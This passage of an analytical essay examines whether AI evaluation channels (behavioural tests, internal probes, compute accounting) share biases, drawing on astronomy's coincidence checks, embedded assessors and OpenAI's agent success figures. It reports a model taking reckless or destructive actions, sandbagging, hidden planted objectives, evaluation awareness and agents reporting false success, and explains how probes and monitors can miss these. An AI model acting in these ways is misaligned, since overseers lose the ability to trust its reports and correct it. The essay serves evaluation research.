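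Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain deception and that half of those cases are visible in the model's behaviour. A behavioural test flags the 50 visible cases. A probe that catches 95 percent of deception, run only on those 50, will confirm about 48. The two channels agree on nearly every flagged case, but neither detects the other 50, because the probe never runs on them. Running the probe on every transcript would catch about 95 of the 100 deceptive cases, but would also wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 honest transcripts.

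A directed search can still explain a behavioural finding. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that it represented those actions as transgressive while taking them. This makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, though it does not show how often the behaviour occurs. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of interpretability, and a plausible internal explanation for a known result could easily create such confidence.

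Some internal research avoids this selectivity. Anthropic's awareness scores for Mythos 5.2 came from every transcript in the audit, not just the suspicious ones.

Selective publication could create a similar illusion. Suppose that probes and behavioural tests agree in half of all studies, and that researchers publish 80 percent of the studies that find agreement but only 40 percent of the rest. Readers would see agreement in two-thirds of published studies. No study appears to have measured this effect in AI evaluation. Any selection is only partial, because researchers also publish conflicting results, such as the general deception probe's failure to do much better than guessing on deliberate underperformance.

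### What the channels still add

The best reason to keep using several channels is that no shared cause affects all of them equally. A model that recognises a test may underperform on it, but it cannot change its training compute. A leaked answer can raise a score without giving the model the skills to finish an unfamiliar task. In the earlier case of identical denials, the probe added information the transcripts lacked, and researchers could confirm it without a grader's opinion because they had trained the hidden goals themselves.

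A channel does not have to be completely independent to be useful. In the example with the 3-point bias, a third positive from a channel with the same bias lowered the likelihood ratio from 21 to 17. If the bias misleads the third channel only half the time, the ratio rises to about 34. If it does so one time in ten, the ratio is about 170. (Each version of the third channel still has the same overall rates of detection and error.)

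Weaker graders can add independent information, but a simple majority vote wastes it. In experiments on graders, errors by leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent graders from 1.88 to 3.83. But a simple majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strongest graders.

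Agreement is most valuable when it goes against the likely shared bias. Leaks raise capability scores, so several leaked benchmarks that agree on a high score prove little. A human check of a model's solution to a new and difficult task is much better evidence. Grader blind spots and developers' incentives make a model look safer, and evaluation awareness usually does too. Agreement that a model is safe is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, but these biases can't easily explain a confirmed case of serious misconduct.

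| Shared cause | Behavioural tests | Internal probes | Compute accounting | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked or faulty benchmarks | Leaks raise scores; faulty keys can raise or lower them | Faulty keys become wrong labels | Inflated scores raise the ability predicted from compute | The dependence is documented, but not the size of the shared error |
| Graders' common mistakes | Overrate weaker and similar models; may miss sabotage | Probes copy mistakes in the labels | Affected only through graded benchmarks | Correlated errors among graders; an effect across channels is plausible |
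| Reliance on developers | Possible wrong version or limited access; incentives favour good results | Same version, often with the developer's own probes | Reported figures may be too high or too low | The dependence is documented; a bias is plausible |
| Evaluation awareness | Usually makes models look safer, sometimes more reckless; may lower capability scores | Probes may detect staging instead of deception | No effect on the operations counted | An effect on behaviour; a joint effect on probes is plausible |
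| Selective follow-up | Determines which cases receive attention | Agreement looks too common and hidden cases stay hidden | Little effect | The practice is documented, but not its effect |
| Selective publication | Agreement with other channels looks too common | Same effect | Same effect | Nothing yet; the effect is plausible |

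## Which of the astronomers' checks work for AI, and where does the comparison fail?

Gravitational-wave physicists went beyond recognizing that channels may share a bias. They measured how often their detectors agreed by accident and what happened when the same noise reached both. AI evaluators could copy most of these checks but have done only some.

| Astronomers' check | AI counterpart | Has anyone tried it? |
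|---|---|---|
| Background rate | Run the whole evaluation on models known to lack the capability | For single graders and probes, but apparently not for a whole evaluation |
| Time slide | Pair each probe reading with behaviour from an unrelated run | Apparently not |
| Blind injection | Audit models with planted traits | Yes |
| Coherent injection | Add or remove signs of testing while watching two channels | Only with the channels studied separately |
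| Upper limit | State a "cannot do" claim with the effort spent on elicitation | In part |

### Background rates

To find an evaluation's background rate, evaluators would apply the entire procedure to models that lack the capability and count how often they wrongly concluded that a model had it. The procedure includes the prompting, the grading, any internal probe and the final human judgement. Measuring each part separately is not enough, because a later step can correct an earlier mistake. In AISI's sabotage tests, for example, human reviewers overturned every one of the grading model's flags that they checked.

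To estimate the false-alarm rate, evaluators could use old models, small models, or models whose developers kept the relevant material out of training. They would need many such models, because even if 30 produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be almost 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Models trained on similar text may also fail together. With a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, 30 models would provide only as much evidence as about 4.4 independent ones.

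Small models are also a poor guide to how often a strong model would pass a test without the skill it measures. A small model may miss a loophole in the grading program that a strong model without the skill might easily find, in which case the background rate from small models would be too low. Kamiokande-II avoided this problem because its quiet periods came from the same detector as the neutrino burst.

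### Shuffled pairs

Suppose that evaluators record 1,000 runs of a model. A probe flags 50 of them, a behavioural test flags 40, and 15 runs get both flags. If the flags had nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap would be

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2 runs.

An overlap of 15 is far more than chance would produce. Evaluators can confirm this by pairing each probe reading with the behaviour from a randomly chosen run, counting the overlaps and repeating many times.

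Shuffling removes a shared bias along with any real connection, just as time slides removed shared noise from LIGO's data. Evaluators can partly avoid this by shuffling only among runs of the same kind. Suppose that 100 of the runs were staged temptations and 900 were ordinary jobs. The probe flagged 40 of the staged runs and 10 of the ordinary ones, and the behavioural test flagged 36 and 4. Shuffling within each group gives an expected overlap of

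(100 × 0.40 × 0.36) + (900 × 10/900 × 4/900) ≈ 14.4 runs.

That accounts for almost all of the 15. Both channels flag staged scenarios more often, but there is little sign that they flag the same bad runs within each group.

Evaluators can group runs only by causes they have thought of. Grouping also fails when the shared mistake varies from run to run. For example, if the same grader scored the behaviour and labelled the probe's training examples, its blind spots could produce agreement within every group.

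### Planted traits

Blind injections have the closest counterpart in AI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams that didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and failed to find it.

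Seth and Sankarapu cite this exercise as evidence that interpretability tools help uncover hidden objectives. The exercise cannot isolate the tools' contribution, because the team that failed also lacked the training data, which the other teams could search for clues. All four teams examined the same model, so the exercise amounts to one injection, like LIGO's in 2010. To show with 95 percent confidence that auditors find at least 90 percent of planted traits, auditors would have to succeed on 29 different models in a row. And because the model did have a hidden objective, the exercise could not measure how often auditors report one that does not exist.

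*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a later exercise that included models without the planted trait. One team trained several models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tested the models' behaviour, examined their internal activity and trained them further, but could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the ordinary ones.

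Further training on correct examples of the task did consistently restore the underperforming models' full performance. It sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. This ambiguity matters little for a capability claim, since evaluators mainly want to know how well the model can perform. It is a serious problem when they are assessing risk, because deliberate underperformance would itself be evidence of danger.

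Planted traits may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Physicists can inject a realistic merger signal because the theory of gravity predicts the shape of the wave, but nobody can yet say what a hidden objective that arose by accident would look like inside a model.

### Signs of testing

Janssens and colleagues sent the same magnetic noise into both LIGO sites and could see how much false agreement a shared disturbance produced. In AI, evaluation awareness is the obvious disturbance to try. Anthropic has suppressed it inside a model and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. A full counterpart to the LIGO experiment would measure the effect on a behavioural test and a probe at the same time.

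If researchers only removed the signs of testing and compared the two channels, the result would be hard to interpret. If the model then misbehaved more, an accurate probe for misconduct should also raise more alarms. A rise in both could mean that both channels work or that both respond to the signs of testing.

Evaluators could separate these explanations in two steps:

1. Take finished transcripts of honest work, add or remove signs of testing in the surrounding text, and replay them through the model. The work is the same each time, so any change in the probe's readings must come from the signs.
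2. Let the model do the tasks afresh, with and without the signs, and have people count the cases of misconduct.

The replayed transcripts would serve the same purpose as LIGO's magnetometers, which is to show the disturbance without the signal. Suppose the probe catches 95 percent of misconduct, and flags 1 percent of honest transcripts that have no signs of testing but 6 percent of those that do. If one run in 100 contains misconduct, about half of the probe's alarms are right when there are no signs of testing, but only one in seven when there are.

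The disturbance should also be mild. The attempt to subtract LIGO's injected noise may have failed because the noise was extremely strong. Large changes to a model's activations could likewise cause effects that ordinary evaluation awareness does not. Editing the text of a task is milder and easier to interpret.

### Upper limits on what a model can do

When IceCube found no neutrinos from the 2017 merger, its team published an upper limit that depended on the detector's sensitivity. A claim that a model cannot do something needs the same kind of limit. An invented example is: "In 50 attempts, with full software tools, 24 hours per attempt and two weeks of expert work on the prompts, the model never completed the attack." If the attempts are independent, this result rules out a success rate above about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

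The 50 attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a bad prompt can spoil all of them. If evaluators have only a 60 percent chance of bringing out a capability of this kind when a model has it, even an unlimited number of failures would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.4, or 2.5 to 1, against the capability. Evaluators can raise that limit through better elicitation, but not by making more attempts.

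Evaluators could use planted traits to estimate the 60 percent, by taking models with a known but hidden ability and counting how often their methods bring it out. The AISI exercise suggests that those methods should include further training. But further training requires correct examples, which evaluators will not have for a task that nobody has solved.

### Assessors inside the companies

Most of these checks require more access than outsiders usually get. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but according to EconoTimes'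 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Transluce accepts no payment for the review. METR will examine misconduct during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly for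 OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. The rights to publish also differ:

| Assessor | What it can publish | Main restrictions |
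|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Results of its risk assessments | Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, including the questions it could not assess | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs a formal attestation or its own confirmation to use what employees say |
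| Transluce at OpenAI | A report under its own editorial control, including which requests for access OpenAI declined | OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

These arrangements mainly reduce outsiders' dependence on what a developer chooses to show them. An assessor inside the company may be able to check which version of a model the evaluators tested, or examine runs that nobody had flagged. Assessors can also start earlier in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier.

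Working inside a company doesn't by itself protect an assessor from leaked benchmarks, graders that share blind spots, or evaluation awareness. An assessor who relies on the company's own tests and graders inherits their errors. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests, which should help.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which findings depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. Redacting on this basis may remove the strongest evidence of rapid progress, which would make progress look slower to anyone who sees only the public part.

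*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a discrepancy that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In a private version of the same report, Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's calculation used Anthropic's figures, so it did not independently confirm Anthropic's estimate, but METR's access did expose the difference between the public and private wording.

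Short pilots also leave long gaps. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter.

### OpenAI's 46 percent

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how much of the company's research AI agents now do. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

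#### The success rate itself

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, explains how the company had measured success until then. An AI classifier judged the outcome of each task, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would need. If OpenAI used the same method in November, the 46 percent figure could be wrong in several ways.

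Leaving out uncertain cases could matter most. If they made up 20 percent of tasks, the true success rate could be from 37 to 57 percent. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because success is hardest to establish on open-ended work, where models tend to do worse. In METR's November tests, for example, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

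The classifier's mistakes would probably have a smaller effect. If it recognised 95 percent of successes but also accepted 10 percent of failures, a measured rate of 46 percent would mean a true rate of about 42 percent. The comparison with March is more vulnerable to these mistakes. If newer agents' failures look more convincing, the classifier would accept more of them and exaggerate the improvement.

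The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Suppose these were the only two kinds of task and the success rates never changed. If the share of checks rose from 10 to 39 percent, the overall success rate would rise from 30 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. The changing mix could therefore explain a large part of the increase, but not all of it, because no mix of the two would give a rate as low as the 23 percent in March.

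Whether the AI worked unaided also matters. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so counting the assisted successes would more than double the success rate for tasks of that length.

#### Evidence from other channels

METR's time horizons are behavioural evidence from outside OpenAI. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on its tasks, whereas OpenAI estimated the times. The two sources disagree widely. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50 percent horizon is about a working week. If its success rate falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's does, it should complete about 83 percent of three-hour tasks, not 46 percent.

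On the same curve, a 46 percent success rate on three-hour tasks implies a horizon of about 2.3 hours, and 35 percent on six-hour tasks implies about 2.1 hours. These estimates agree well, but any fault in OpenAI's classifier would affect both. The curve also implies that the agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 13 minutes or less. Naam's figures imply 12 minutes, but this agreement adds little evidence because Naam also started from OpenAI's data.

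OpenAI and METR could both have measured well and still disagree, because OpenAI's researchers may delegate tasks that are vague or impossible, and some may use weaker agents. METR's result is good evidence that the best agents can finish long, well-defined tasks, while OpenAI's is better evidence of how often agents succeed at the work people actually give them.

None of the measures in OpenAI's November report is an internal probe. A probe could help find tasks where an agent had detected a failure but reported success. But if OpenAI trained the probe on the classifier's labels, it would repeat the classifier's mistakes.

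Compute accounting is too imprecise to determine whether the success rate should be 30 or 46 percent. The closest evidence from training is OpenAI's published measurements of how well 13 models predict text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The faster decline makes a real improvement in the agents more plausible. But if recent training data contained more code like OpenAI's, the prediction error would also fall, and the agents would improve more on OpenAI's tasks than elsewhere.

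Anthropic has reported a similar trend. By its own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings for that figure, and it could count as "leading" a task even if humans supervised it. The two companies' results therefore measure different things, and both may depend on AI graders that make similar mistakes.

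| Evidence | What it shares with the 46 percent | What would make a more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Some of the same models, but not the tasks, times or classifier | Adding vague, unfinished tasks like those researchers delegate |
| An internal probe (none reported) | The classifier's mistakes, if its verdicts supply the labels | Labels from failures that people have confirmed |
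| Prediction error on OpenAI's code | The company and its codebase | New code from another organisation |
| Anthropic's measure of AI-led work | Possibly the common mistakes of AI graders | Human ratings of a random sample |

#### A better test of the claim

The most direct check would be for an outside assessor to randomly sample delegated tasks, including those with uncertain outcomes. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing which agent had done the work, or when. Skilled workers would do some of the tasks to check the time estimates. With 400 tasks, the margin of error on a rate near 46 percent would be about 5 percentage points.

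To test the improvement since March, the assessor could give the March and October agents the same tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a similar design, randomly assigning people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6. Because there was only one task, a change in the mix of tasks could not have produced this difference, but the result may not apply to other kinds of research.

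Publishing examples of the agents' work would also help. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Outsiders cannot check a success rate this way unless they can see the work behind it. OpenAI's first embedded assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they are unlikely to show whether the 46 percent figure is correct.

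### Where the analogy breaks down

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas observing a neutron star through a telescope does not change its behaviour. Training can also make a check less reliable, a problem astronomers don't have because their sources are not adjusted to pass their checks. If a developer trains a model until a probe stops raising alarms, the model may still be misbehaving in ways the probe no longer detects.

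The best reply is to collect evidence where there is no test to recognise. Apollo's pilot will examine whether models attempt subversion during OpenAI's ordinary internal use. A model might suspect that its ordinary work is also a test, but if that suspicion made it behave well, its users would benefit. Evaluators can also withhold some probes and scenarios from the people who train the model. Records of ordinary use are weaker evidence about rare and serious misconduct, which may not appear in them until it has done damage.

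Astronomers can also predict how their channels should agree. Before 2017, they had already chosen a six-second window for gamma rays from a neutron-star merger, so a match within two seconds was impressive. For AI, no theory predicts what probe reading should accompany a 46 percent success rate. Without one, evaluators can keep trying probes and thresholds until something matches by chance, just as astronomers can find chance matches by searching many parts of the sky.

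Evaluators can reply that predictions can be useful without coming from a fundamental theory. They can plant a trait, measure how each channel responds, and write down what they expect before they test a new model. They can also test causal predictions by intervening on a model. If a feature causes the model to refuse, suppressing it should reduce refusals. Astronomers relied on the neutrinos from SN 1987A as evidence of a collapse, although their models still do not explain the last few neutrinos detected. But calibration with planted traits is reliable only to the extent that those traits resemble natural ones, and nobody knows how closely they do.

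The third difference is that AI models change quickly. IceCube could combine 13 years of data on NGC 1068 because the galaxy stayed much the same. A developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may be more capable, recognise tests more often and represent deception differently. A probe's false-alarm rate on the old model is therefore only a rough guide to its rate on the new one. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

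But evaluators have an advantage over astronomers, because a developer can store a model and run it again under new conditions, while nobody can repeat the 2017 merger. If developers kept old versions available, evaluators could run each new test on earlier models and each old test on the latest one, to tell whether a change in the results came from the model or from the test. OpenAI has already made a comparison of this kind by measuring 13 models on one fixed dataset.
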